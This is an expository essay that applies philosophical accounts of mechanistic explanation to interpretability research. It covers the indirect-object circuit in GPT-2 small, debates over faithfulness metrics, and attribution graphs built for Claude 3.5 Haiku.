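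Many mechanists have since settled on a looser definition, in which a mechanism consists of parts whose activities and interactions are organised so as to be responsible for a phenomenon. The result no longer has to be regular or useful. Povich, in *Mechanistic Explanation in Psychology*, reports a rough consensus that "responsible" can mean producing, underlying or maintaining the phenomenon. Some critics think this definition is so loose that it is trivial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds that it still excludes several things, including correlations, jigsaw puzzles (whose pieces are arranged but don't do anything) and relations of mathematical necessity. The last exclusion raises an awkward question about neural networks.

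Woodward, the leading interventionist, proposed the further condition that it should be possible to change how one part behaves without changing the rules the other parts follow. Networks meet this condition easily. When researchers ablate a head, later heads may produce different outputs, but their weights stay the same, so they still apply the same functions to new inputs.

### Levels and sketches

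Mechanisms usually contain other mechanisms. The opening of a sodium channel is a component in depolarisation, which is a component in the signalling between nerve cells. Mechanists say that one activity is at a lower level than another if the first is a working part of the second. In GPT-2 small, multiplying a query with a key is at a lower level than a head's copying of a name, which in turn is at a lower level than the choice between "Mary" and "John". Levels in this sense don't depend on size. A head involves far more arithmetic than a single neuron in an MLP block, but it isn't at a higher level, because the neuron isn't part of the head.

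Every explanation has to stop at some level of detail, and Machamer and colleagues let each field decide which. Molecular neurobiologists stop at molecules and ions, and rarely ask how quantum physics explains chemical bonds. Interpretability researchers usually stop at vectors and arithmetic. How the hardware multiplies two matrices matters to a chip designer, but it wouldn't help explain why the model answered "Mary".

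Few descriptions are complete, even at one level. Machamer and colleagues distinguish a schema, which omits details that researchers could fill in, from a sketch, which has gaps that nobody can fill yet. "DNA → RNA → protein" is a schema. The biochemist Paul Zamecnik's 1953 diagram of protein synthesis was a sketch because it had nothing that could put the amino acids in the right order, though it included the energy supply and the site in the cell.

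The order of amino acids in a protein comes from hydrogen bonds between messenger RNA, which is a copy of the DNA, and the transfer RNAs that deliver the amino acids. In 1954 James Watson proposed a different mechanism, adapted from an idea of the physicist George Gamow. He suggested that RNA contains holes of different shapes and that each amino acid falls into the hole that fits it. His proposal had entities, a suitable activity and a clear organisation, but it was wrong. Most RNA is in ribosomes, the particles where cells assemble proteins, and ribosomal RNA turned out to be very similar in species whose DNA was very different. Holes in such similar RNA could hardly have produced such different proteins.

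Watson's proposal shows that a description can make a phenomenon intelligible and still be false. Mechanists call a description of how something could work a how-possibly account, and they require more evidence to show that it actually works that way. The three-step procedure suggested earlier for the Mary sentence (in short, drop the repeated name and output the other) is a how-possibly account. GPT-2 small's high accuracy doesn't show that it uses this procedure, because many others would give the same answers. To show that it does, researchers have to find the components that carry out the steps.

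### Taking a system apart and putting it back together

Bechtel and Abrahamsen describe two kinds of decomposition that scientists usually use to explain a mechanism. In functional decomposition, they start with the behaviour of the whole and work out which simpler operations could produce it. In structural decomposition, they divide the system into pieces. Researchers in different fields often do these two tasks. For example, biochemists identified many of the reactions by which cells extract energy, while microscopists mapped the folds and membranes inside the cell without knowing what they were for.

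Only some ways of dividing a system help to explain its behaviour. Craver notes that one could dice any system into cubes, but the individual cubes would not do anything explanatory. Scientists want *working parts*, the pieces that perform the operations in the functional decomposition.

Localisation means linking an operation to a part. Cell biologists localised one major operation of energy extraction in the fluid of the cell, another in the interior of the mitochondria (small bodies within the cell), and a third in the folds of the mitochondria's inner membrane. A successful link is evidence that both the operation and the part exist. Microscopists had reported the Golgi apparatus in cells since the nineteenth century, but in 1949 Albert Claude and George Palade argued that it was an artefact of staining. They made similar-looking structures out of materials much like the stains. Palade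 later found that newly made proteins migrate to this region of the cell, which concentrates them into small sacs for release. Serious investigators stopped doubting that the structure existed once they knew its function.

When researchers say that certain heads in GPT-2 small copy the right name to the output, they are localising an operation in the same sense. They have an advantage over biologists in starting with a structural decomposition, since engineers wrote the heads and blocks into the code. But training determined what each head does, so some heads might be no better as explanatory parts than arbitrary cubes. Mechanists offer little advice on how to divide a system into the right parts before anyone knows its operations. In practice, researchers revise the division into parts and the division into operations until the two fit.

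The last step, which philosophers often call recomposition, is to work out how the parts together produce the phenomenon. People do this partly by imagining a diagram in motion, and they aren't very good at it. Bechtel and Abrahamsen cite experiments by Mary Hegarty in which people worked out the motion of pulleys one at a time, although the pulleys all moved together, and found it harder to reason backwards through the system than forwards. When many parts interact, people lose track of some of the changes, so scientists turn to scale models or computer simulations.

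Interpretability researchers can run the network itself, so simulating their account of it would be more useful than simulating the network. A plausible account of how a dozen heads interact may not give the right answer when someone works it through, and it can leave out interactions like those involving the backup heads in GPT-2 small.

### Two questions about a balloon

In 1984 the philosopher Wesley Salmon distinguished two ways of explaining something causally. An etiological explanation cites what led up to it, and a constitutive explanation describes the mechanism inside it. Siegel and Craver (2023), in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, illustrate the difference with a balloon that pops after Anna heats it with a hair dryer. The ideal gas law helps to explain why it popped:

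$$pV = nRT$$

Here $p$ is the pressure of the gas, $V$ its volume, $n$ the amount of gas, $R$ a constant and $T$ the temperature. If the pressure and the amount stay the same, heating the gas from 300 to 330 kelvin increases its volume by 10%. So Anna stretched the balloon by heating it, and less heat would have stretched it less. But the gas law doesn't explain why gases expand when heated, because it only states that fact in symbols. The constitutive explanation is that heat increases the average energy of the molecules' motion, so together they push harder on the walls of the container.

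A *phenomenal model*, as mechanists use the term, describes a system's inputs and outputs but nothing inside it. Such a model helps specify what needs explaining, and it can serve in an etiological explanation, as the gas law does for Anna's balloon. But it provides no constitutive explanation. The standard example is the claim that a sleeping pill works because it has a "dormitive virtue", which only means that it makes people sleep.

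In 2011 David Kaplan and Carl Craver proposed a mapping requirement that separates constitutive explanations from phenomenal models. The variables in an explanatory model must correspond to components, activities, properties or organisational features of the mechanism, and the dependencies between the variables must correspond to causal relations between the components. Kaplan and Craver claim only that a model with nothing in it about the mechanism can't explain how the mechanism works. They don't ask for every detail or claim that a more detailed model is always better.

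Even a perfectly accurate table of which name GPT-2 small favours for every arrangement of names would be a phenomenal model. The causal graphs whose variables are concepts in the input are also phenomenal models, and can serve only in etiological explanations. A causal graph of activations is better because its variables stand for something inside the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's layer-by-layer standard of faithfulness is similar to the mapping requirement but stricter.

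Siegel and Craver tell the balloon story because of a dispute over whether mechanists and interventionists disagree at all. Woodward in 2017 and Michael Rescorla in 2018 both accused mechanists of rejecting good explanations. As Siegel and Craver reconstruct Woodward and Rescorla's argument, mechanists accept a model as an explanation only if it describes a mechanism. The gas law doesn't describe one, so mechanists have to say that it explains nothing, which is absurd.

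Rescorla was mainly defending Bayesian models of perception. These predict what people will perceive, given the light that reaches their eyes and their prior expectations, and show how the perception would change if either were different. They do not include neurons. Woodward's example was a type of network model of memory that leaves out most neural detail but accounts for how a partial cue can bring back a whole memory.

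Siegel and Craver reply that the first premise is false. They speak for mechanists, including Craver himself, Kaplan and Stuart Glennan, who have adopted Woodward's account of what makes a cause relevant. These mechanists hold that a model can explain a phenomenon by citing either a relevant earlier cause or a relevant feature of the mechanism. A Bayesian model can therefore explain why someone perceived a green circle on a particular occasion, but not why the visual system roughly follows Bayes' rule, because that explanation requires facts about the brain. On this view the two traditions complement each other, because interventionists explain what causes are and mechanists add an account of how parts explain wholes.

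This is convincing for the gas law, but it works only for some mechanists. Siegel and Craver concede that Machamer and a few others presented the two views as rivals, and that Salmon denied that the gas law had explanatory value. Woodward's memory models are also harder to classify. Siegel and Craver would count such a model as an incomplete constitutive explanation if it captures how the real mechanism is organised, even when it leaves out the specific neural parts.

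Weiskopf, in *Models and Mechanisms in Psychological Explanation* (2011), argued that certain models of cognition are not mechanistic but still meet the standards of good explanation. If a model can be mechanistic without identifying any parts, some of these models may be mechanistic after all, and the disagreement would be mostly about the word "mechanistic". Oddly, any causal graph of a language model's activations would then also count as an incomplete description of a mechanism if it had the right dependencies, even if its nodes were random directions in the residual stream.

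### Which parts are relevant

Mechanists therefore need a way to tell the parts that belong to a mechanism from things that merely happen to be inside the system. They call this relation *constitutive relevance*, and Siegel and Craver show why ordinary interventionist findings don't establish it. Suppose a brain region becomes active when people recall something, they can't recall it after surgeons remove the region, and stimulating the region brings back memories. All these findings could be true of a region that plays no part in memory. It might be active only because it receives signals from one that does. The surgery might have caused swelling in neighbouring tissue, and the stimulation might have spread beyond the region.

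In 2007 Craver proposed a test that combines interventions in two directions, called *mutual manipulability*. Let $S$ be a system whose behaviour is $\psi$, and let $X$ be something whose activity is $\phi$. Craver counts $X$'s activity as a component of the mechanism if

1. $X$ is inside $S$,
2. some ideal intervention on $\phi$ changes $\psi$, and
3. some ideal intervention on $\psi$ changes $\phi$.

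An ideal intervention changes its target and affects the other variable only through that target. The third condition helps exclude background conditions. For example, stopping someone's heart will stop them from recalling a word, but getting them to recall a word has almost no effect on their heartbeat. Craver proposed the test only as a sufficient condition, and he discussed relevant parts that fail it.

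Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter objected that no intervention can meet the third condition. *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms*, a Brains blog post written in connection with a later paper by Baumgartner and Lorenzo Casini, explains that one of the variables is part of the other, so nobody can manipulate them independently. For example, recalling a word partly consists in what certain neurons do, so making a person recall a word changes those neurons as part of the same event. Philosophers call such an intervention "fat-handed" because it changes several relevant variables at once. It also seems wrong to say that a whole causes its own parts. As the philosopher David Lewis pointed out, saying a whole sentence doesn't cause the saying of its first half.

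Some philosophers conclude that mutual manipulability is at most evidence for constitutive relevance, and that the relation itself must be something else. There are several proposals:

- Craver and Bechtel, in *Top-down causation without top-down causes* (2007), argue that apparent causation between levels combines ordinary causation within a level with a non-causal relation between part and whole. Hearing a question causes changes in some neurons, which cause changes in others, and the activity of all these neurons makes up the act of recall.
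- Craver, Glennan and Povich proposed in 2021 that a component is something causally *between* the mechanism's input and its output. The experiment behind the third condition then consists of changing the input and observing the part, while the experiment behind the second consists of changing the part and observing the output. Both test ordinary causal claims.
- Baumgartner and Casini turn the problem into a method. If no intervention on the whole ever leaves a certain set of parts unchanged, the best explanation may be that these parts make up the whole.
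- Mark Couch drops interventions from the definition. For him, a component is a non-redundant part of some mechanism that is sufficient for the phenomenon, even if another mechanism could have produced it too.

The second proposal suits neural networks best. The input is the prompt and the output is the set of logits, so researchers can change the prompt and record an activation, then change the activation and record the logits, and they routinely do both. Baumgartner and Gebharter's objection has little force here, because neither experiment requires intervening on the behaviour as a whole. But the proposal also brings constitutive relevance very close to causal mediation, a notion from the causal-graph approach.

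In the three-equation model from the previous section, $h_1$ equals $x$, $h_2$ equals $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - h_1)$, and $y$ is their sum. The variable $h_1$ passes both tests, because it changes whenever $x$ changes and setting it to 2 changes $y$. The backup $h_2$ fails one of them. Setting it to 1 changes $y$, but it stays at 0 for every value of $x$ while $h_1$ is working normally. This seems right if the phenomenon is that $y$ equals $x$, since $h_2$ contributes nothing to that. If the phenomenon is instead that $y$ *still* equals $x$ after someone has set $h_1$ to 0, then $h_2$ is the most important part. Mechanists expect a part's importance to depend on the phenomenon in this way, because they hold that every mechanism is the mechanism of some particular phenomenon. The backup heads in GPT-2 small are a less clear-cut case, since they already contribute a little before any damage.

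Couch's definition also handles the backup sensibly. With $x = 1$, the route through $h_1$ is enough to make $y$ equal 1, and $h_1$ is not redundant within that route, so $h_1$ qualifies even though a second route exists.

Random directions are more troublesome because they pass the mutual manipulability test as easily as a head that copies names. The prompt affects almost all of them, and almost all have some effect on the logits, so they are causally between input and output. The scaling factor in the final normalisation passes too. Researchers can require a large effect, or one that is specific to names, but then they are using size or specificity to pick out the components, and interventionists can measure both without any theory of mechanisms. In neuroscience the test is more selective, because the first condition has already narrowed the candidates to physical pieces of a brain.

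### Whether a program can have parts

The first condition is hard even to state for a network. A trained network is a mathematical function, and mathematical relations were on the list of things that aren't mechanisms, because a fact such as two times three being six doesn't make anything happen.

Machamer and colleagues briefly discuss a similar case, in which a biologist writes an algorithm that captures how the order of bases in DNA determines the order of amino acids in a protein. The algorithm represents a mechanism in cells, but they say that once it runs on a computer, it becomes an actual mechanism "of a very different kind". By the same reasoning, the file that holds GPT-2 small's weights is not a mechanism, just as a blueprint is not, and a mechanism exists only while a computer runs the model.

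This answer makes the network physical but may give it the wrong parts. To run a model quickly, software splits large matrix multiplications among many processing units, and it may split them differently on another machine, so no fixed piece of silicon corresponds to a particular head. If the parts had to be pieces of hardware, mechanistic interpretability would be studying the wrong things.

Mechanists can count attention heads as parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows components to be distributed and to cross the intuitive boundaries of objects. Bechtel and Abrahamsen apply functional decomposition to information processing. In their account, representations play the role that chemical compounds play in a cell, and operations move or alter them. A head can then be a part because of the operation it performs, regardless of where in the hardware that operation takes place.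 This extension is reasonable, since people explain ordinary software in much the same way.

It does weaken one source of evidence, however. Palade changed his mind about the Golgi apparatus because a structure microscopists had identified turned out to match an operation biochemists could trace, so the evidence for each supported the other. For an attention head, the closest thing to an independently identified structure is its place in the code. A direction in the residual stream has no such place, so the case for calling it a part rests entirely on what it seems to do.

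An early version of Glennan's account also required that one could in principle remove a part from its mechanism and study it in another context. An attention head meets this requirement only partly. Researchers can compute its output for any input vectors, but that output counts as copying a name only because of how later layers and the final matrix process it.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues focus more on how researchers can justify calling something a part than on what a part is. They set out five principles for studying networks, drawn mostly from neuroscientists' experience, and also warn that every result depends partly on how researchers measured it.

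Their first principle is to treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis. In the prefrontal cortex, researchers could still decode information about a task from the activity of many neurons after excluding every neuron that individually responded to it. Studying only single neurons would have missed this. The second principle is to check whether the system uses the information that researchers can decode. This is a familiar problem with probes, and it also arises in brains. The category of an object can be decoded from much of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise it.

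The third principle, which separates causal relevance from causal role, comes closest to the mechanists' demand for activities. When researchers briefly silence a certain brain region in a zebra finch, the bird's song suffers at once. When they destroy the region permanently, the song suffers for a while and then recovers. The sudden silencing had disturbed other regions downstream, so its effect was a poor guide to what the silenced region does. Hu and colleagues compare this with self-repair in language models. They advise researchers to state what operation they think a component performs and predict which later quantities should change and which should stay the same, which is a practical way to test a claim that a component "copies" something.

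An experiment on mice best illustrates the fourth principle, which concerns organisation. While a mouse waits to make a movement, neurons in both halves of its brain show activity that predicts the movement. When researchers briefly silenced the relevant area in one half, the normal pattern of activity returned soon afterwards. When they silenced that area in both halves, the pattern had not returned by the end of the waiting period. Apparently, either half can maintain the plan and restore it in the other, which silencing one half alone could not have revealed.

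The fifth principle is to look for what stays the same across training runs, tasks and models, and to reconsider the choice of unit accordingly. Hu and colleagues cite work in which a circuit's algorithm remained fairly consistent during training and across model sizes, while the heads that carried it out changed. They suggest that in such cases the stable explanation may be the more abstract one. A mechanist can accept this, because a schema can leave open which components fill its slots. But components must still fill those slots in each model, and if they keep changing, we may learn little about the heads in one model from a good description of the heads in another.

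## Two circuits read as causal graphs and as mechanisms

Researchers can describe the circuit that completes the Mary sentence without saying what any head does. They can list the heads by number and draw an arrow wherever intervening on one head changes another head or the output. Wang and colleagues drew such a graph in 2022, but they also gave each head a role, such as moving a name. These roles make their account a candidate mechanism, and supporting them requires different evidence than supporting the arrows does.

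### From the answer back to the repeated name

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits using path patching, which tests what one head passes to a chosen receiver. They replaced a head's output with its output on a matching sentence that had three unrelated names, none repeated. They then averaged the change in the gap between the logits of the right and wrong names over more than 200 pairs of sentences.

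When the receiver was the final logits, patching only a few heads had a large effect. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 shrank the gap, and patching 10.7 and 11.10 widened it. (The number before the point is the layer, counting from zero.) The queries of the first three heads depended mainly on four heads in layers 7 and 8, whose values depended on heads acting at the second "John". Some of the heads acting there attend to the first "John" and others to "went", the word after it. The heads that attend to "went" rely on heads 2.2 and 4.11, which attend from each word to the previous one. The researchers found a last group by removing 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 together and looking for heads that had taken over their role.

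| Class | Heads | Acts at | Attends mainly to | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | "went" | first "John" | records which word came before |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | second "John" | first "John" | signals the repetition and where the earlier "John" was |
| Induction | 4 | second "John" | "went" | gives the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | 4 | final "to" | second "John" | steers the name movers away from "John" |
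| Name mover | 3 | final "to" | "Mary" | copies "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | final "to" | "Mary" | lowers the score of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 8 | final "to" | varies | raises "Mary" when the name movers are missing |

These classes total 26 heads, although Wang and colleagues give 28 in the conference abstract. The steps, in the order the network computes them, resemble a short procedure of listing the names, dropping the repeated one and outputting the other. The early heads detect that "John" has occurred before, the S-inhibition heads (S for "subject") carry this information to the end of the sentence, and the name movers attend to "Mary" and copy it.

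### What "name mover" adds to "head 9.9"

The arrow from head 9.9 to the logits means that replacing the head's direct contribution shrinks the gap between the logits for "Mary" and "John". Replacing the contribution of a head that ignored "Mary" and lowered the logit for "John" would also shrink the gap. The graph is enough to predict the effects of similar interventions on similar sentences, but a patching score can't establish that the head is a "name mover", because that is a claim about what the head does.

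The head's attention to "Mary" is not enough to show that it copies the name, either. Millière and Buckner warn that attention patterns alone reveal little about how information flows through a network, because a head may attend to a word and write something unrelated to it. Wang and colleagues also examined what the name movers write. The more these heads attended to a name, the more they raised its logit, with a correlation above 0.81. The researchers then computed what each head would write if it attended to only one name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This is good evidence of copying, and it depends on the head's weights rather than on the gap in the Mary sentences.

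The S-inhibition heads got their name from an effect on other heads: when the researchers patched them, the name movers attended more to the first "John". To find out what these heads transmit, Wang and colleagues replaced their outputs with outputs from altered sentences. The unaltered gap was 3.55 logits. With outputs from sentences that had different names in the same places, it was still 2.45. But with outputs from sentences in which the two names in the first clause had swapped places, it fell to −0.99, so the model preferred "John". A simple sum fits all six combinations they tried fairly well:

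$$\text{gap} \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

Here $S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 if the signal about the position of the first "John" is correct and −1 if it is reversed. $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 1 if the signal about the name itself is correct, 0 if it is unrelated and −1 if it is reversed.

So the network seems to exclude a position in the sentence more than it excludes a name. The rules "drop the repeated name" and "ignore the position where the repeated name first appeared" give the same answer on every ordinary Mary sentence, so only an intervention that separates the two signals can distinguish them. The mechanist's question about activities is useful here because a graph with an unlabelled arrow from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers would fit either rule.

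Other names in the table have weaker support. Wang and colleagues found that two of the duplicate-token heads also attend to repeated tokens in random text, but did not use the weights to check whether these heads detect repetition or copy positions. The name "induction head" comes from earlier work on heads that continue a repeated sequence. Such a head would normally help to predict "went" after the second "John", but here later heads use its output as a pointer, and the researchers did not work out how. The eight backup name movers are named more for when the researchers noticed them than for what they do. Only four closely resemble name movers. Of the others, two copy both names equally, one favours "John", and one attends to the second "John" and lowers its score.

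We can also use roles to predict how the model will handle new sentences. If it finds the answer by detecting which name is repeated, repeating both names should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", just before the one in which John gives Mary something. The model ranked the wrong name above the right one in 23.4% of these passages, up from 0.7% in the original sentences. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the extra length did not cause the errors. The result supports the general idea of duplicate detection more than the particular circuit, and the researchers concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

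### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test whether the 26 heads are enough, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every other head with its average over the sentences with three unrelated names. They did the same to the circuit's own heads at positions where those heads have no role. Let $F(C)$ be the average gap between the two names when only circuit $C$ is intact, and $F(M)$ the gap for the whole model. They proposed three criteria:

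- *Faithfulness*: $|F(M) - F(C)|$ should be small.
- *Completeness*: for every set of heads $K$ in the circuit, $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ should be small. The circuit and the model should still agree after losing the same heads.
- *Minimality*: for every head $v$ in the circuit, there should be some set $K$ of other heads such that $|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$ is large. Once $K$ is gone, removing $v$ should matter.

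The three-equation model from the discussion of causal graphs shows why faithfulness isn't enough. In that model, $h_1$ copies the input $x$, the backup $h_2$ is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - h_1)$, and $y$ is their sum. Suppose $x = 1$ and removed parts are replaced with 0. A circuit containing only $h_1$ is perfectly faithful, because it gives $y = 1$, as the full model does. But if $K$ is $h_1$, removing it from both makes the circuit give 0 while the model still gives 1, so the circuit is incomplete. Adding $h_2$ makes it complete, and $h_2$ also passes the minimality test, because removing it changes the output once $h_1$ is removed.

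A complete circuit in this sense has to include parts that do nothing while the system is undamaged. That suits an interventionist, who wants the graph to predict what happens under many interventions. A mechanist explaining only the normal behaviour may reasonably leave $h_2$ out. The parts of the mechanism can therefore differ from the nodes of a complete circuit without either account being mistaken.

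The circuit for the Mary sentence produced a logit gap within 0.46 of the model's 3.56, which gives the often-quoted faithfulness score of 87%. Every head also passed the minimality test, though some by only about 1% of the original gap. The circuit did less well on completeness. Tests on random sets of heads and on whole classes revealed no serious problem, but a search for the worst sets found some for which the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09 logits, nearly all of the original gap. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not interpret most of them.

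Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit of thirteen heads, without the negative and backup heads. It differed from the full model by about 0.1 logits, so faithfulness alone gave no reason to prefer the larger circuit. The simpler circuit did clearly worse when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads, but the worst-case search found similarly large failures in both circuits.

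The test also left the MLP blocks running. Removing any single block after the first did little harm, but the model could not do the task when all of them were removed together. The 87% therefore measures how well 26 heads do with the help of every MLP block. The graph is correct in what it covers, but it is incomplete as a mechanism because it omits the blocks' activities.

### How the choice of ablation changes the score

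In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) repeated the faithfulness test with small changes in method. They list six choices the test involves, including whether to replace whole heads or single connections, which values to substitute, and whether to treat token positions separately. Each of the seven earlier studies they compared used a different combination of these choices.

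The changes mattered a good deal for the Mary circuit:

- The original circuit specifies connections, but the original test replaced the outputs of whole heads. When Miller and colleagues replaced only the connections outside the circuit, the score rose well above 100% for the median prompt. The isolated circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did.
- Replacing activations with those from another sentence gave lower scores than replacing them with averages, though for single connections the difference was not statistically significant.
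- Ablating at every token position, instead of only those outside the circuit's specified positions, lowered the scores.
- Averaging over more three-name sentences raised the scores. The original averages came from about seven sentences per template.
- Sentences that begin with "John and Mary" scored higher than those that begin with "Mary and John", with John as the giver in both.

The score also depends on whether the gaps are averaged before or after dividing the circuit's by the model's. Suppose the model's gap is 4 logits on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's gaps are 3 and 1. Dividing the average gaps gives 2/2.25, or 89%, which is how Wang and colleagues computed their score. Averaging the two percentages, 75% and 200%, gives about 138%. The percentage can be enormous on real prompts where the model barely prefers either name, and Miller and colleagues found a few in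 the tens of thousands. Such extremes are not very informative, but the middle half of the scores also spanned up to 50 percentage points, so the circuit matches the model's average behaviour much better than its behaviour on individual sentences.

Miller and colleagues argue that some of these choices change what the circuit is supposed to explain. They studied a tiny transformer compiled from a known program that computes what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One connection carries only token positions, which are the same for every input of a given length. The connection seems unnecessary if its value is replaced with one from another input of the same length, because nothing changes, but it seems essential if its value is set to zero, because that destroys the positional information. Similarly, researchers should use zeros if they want the circuit for the Mary sentence to include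 whatever makes the model output a name at all, and averages if they take that for granted.

Mechanists can accept this, since the choice between zeros and averages helps to specify which phenomenon they are explaining. But other choices in the list, such as whether to average over seven sentences or 100 and whether to take percentages before averaging, affect how well a score measures the circuit, not what the phenomenon is. Mechanists have more reason to worry about these choices than interventionists, who can report the effect of each intervention as performed.

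Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes that researchers state these choices as part of the claim. A score becomes an average over two declared distributions, one for the inputs $X$ and one for the interventions $I$:

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{(X,I)\sim \mathcal{D}\times\Pi}\left[Y(X,I)\right]$$

$Y$, the result of one test, ranges from 0 to 1. If the number of tests $n$ is fixed in advance, the measured average is within $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$ of $\theta$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. By this formula, 738 tests are enough to estimate a score to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. Asiaee also gives intervals that remain valid if researchers check the results as they come in and use them to decide when to stop. On circuits for the Mary task and on small image classifiers, this approach confirmed some high scores and showed that some apparent differences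 between methods lacked statistical support.

This improves reporting, but it doesn't settle which distribution to choose. Asiaee's score also keeps every result between 0 and 1, so when it measures how much of a behaviour a patch restores, anything above 100% counts as exactly 100%. That would hide the sort of overshooting that Miller and colleagues found.

### A graph for one answer

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied a much larger model, the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". It might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a link from Dallas to Austin. To find out which, the researchers used an attribution graph, which traces how parts of the model contributed to one output on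 one prompt.

The nodes are mostly features rather than heads or neurons. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how to build a *replacement model*, in which learned features do the work of the MLP blocks. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and all later ones. With $x^{\ell}$ for the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations $a^{\ell}$ and the imitation $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ of the block's output are

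$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W^{\ell}_{\text{enc}}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell}_{\text{dec}}\,a^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Training adjusts the matrices so that $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is close to the real output while few features are active at once. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

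For a smaller 18-layer model, the best replacement model matched the original's most probable next token on only 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues had left out prompts where the original was wrong or very confident, so the test was harder than ordinary text. To study a particular prompt, they build a *local* replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt, fix the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values from that run, and add back whatever the features failed to reproduce. These corrections appear in the graph as *error nodes*, which have arrows going out but none coming in.

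With the corrections, the local replacement model by construction gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, so the match is no evidence that the two models compute the output in the same way. Error nodes can also hide the part of the computation that matters. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a deliberately garbled request for malware, but nearly all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal.

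Fixing the attention weights and normalisation factors makes the direct influence of one feature on another linear. The arrow from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation on this prompt. The factor $w_{s \to t}$ is the sum over all routes from the source to the target through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads, without passing through another feature. The arrows into a feature add up to its input before the threshold. For example, if a source has activation 5 and $w_{s \to t}$ is 0.4, it contributes 2, and another source might contribute −0.5, for a total of 1.5. Each weight is therefore a direct effect with the sign reversed, since it is the amount the target would lose if the source were zero and everything else stayed the same. It is a direct effect in the local replacement model, however, and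 may differ from the effect in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows. Ameisen and colleagues remove nodes and arrows that contribute little, which typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. They label the remaining features, mainly by looking at texts on which each one is active, and group similar features by hand. In the simplified graph for the Dallas prompt, one path runs from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features to features that promote the word "Austin". Another runs from "capital" features through a group labelled "say a capital". Direct arrows also run from "Dallas" features to "Austin" features, bypassing the "Texas" features.

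### Checking the arrows and the label "Texas"

Because the graph describes a substitute for the original model, Lindsey and colleagues use it to form hypotheses, which they test by intervening on the original. They fixed the groups and labels before measuring any effects. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features became less active, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model give completions that were not capitals. They then suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

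These results are strong evidence that the feature groups affect the answer roughly as the graph predicts, but the tests are less independent of the graph than they may seem:

- To suppress a group, the researchers set it to a negative multiple of its original activation, a state that never occurs in ordinary runs because JumpReLU features can't be negative.
- They apply each change over a range of layers and hold the MLP outputs there at the altered values. The direct effects of the change on features within that range are bound to match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put most weight on effects on the final output.
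- Ameisen and colleagues keep attention fixed during these experiments, so the tests can't reveal effects that work by changing where the model attends.
- They often try several ranges of layers and report the one with the largest effect. Statistics that ignored this selection would make the effect look more certain than it is, which is one of the problems Asiaee tries to solve.

Ameisen and colleagues tested a broader set of feature pairs and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the influence the graphs predicted and the effect of removing the earlier feature. Predictions were reasonably good for effects a few layers later but much worse for effects many layers later, so the test gives decent support for short stretches of a graph and weaker support for a long chain from the prompt to the answer.

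If the feature groups had numbers instead of labels, the graph and the interventions would still show that some groups mediate between the word "Dallas" and the answer "Austin". Calling a group "Texas" adds a claim about what it represents, and "the model works out that Dallas is in Texas" is only justified if that claim is true. The swap with California is the most impressive evidence for the claim, but it would also have worked if the supposed state features were early versions of "Austin" and "Sacramento". The texts on which the features are active are evidence against this alternative. A more direct test would be to insert the California features into a prompt about some other fact, such as the state's governor or largest city, and check whether the answer changed to match California.

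The label is also less specific than the features it covers. One of the "Texas" features is active on text about law and government in Texas, which hardly matters for the Dallas prompt but could matter elsewhere. Labels can also be wrong. From samples of text alone, Ameisen and colleagues at first mistook a feature that detects a 6 being added to a 9 for one that represents any sum ending in 5. They could check that feature on all 10,000 possible problems in adding two-digit numbers, but there is no complete list of relevant cases for checking a "Texas" feature.

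Anthropic has since made this work easier for others to repeat. Its *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library for popular models with public weights. The open-source package *circuit-tracer*, based on the two papers, computes the direct effects between nodes and lets users set features to any value and see how the output changes.

### One answer and a kind of answer

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the examples they published are successes. They describe these examples as existence proofs, meaning that a mechanism operates in at least the case they studied. This success rate is too low to establish how the model usually answers questions about capitals.

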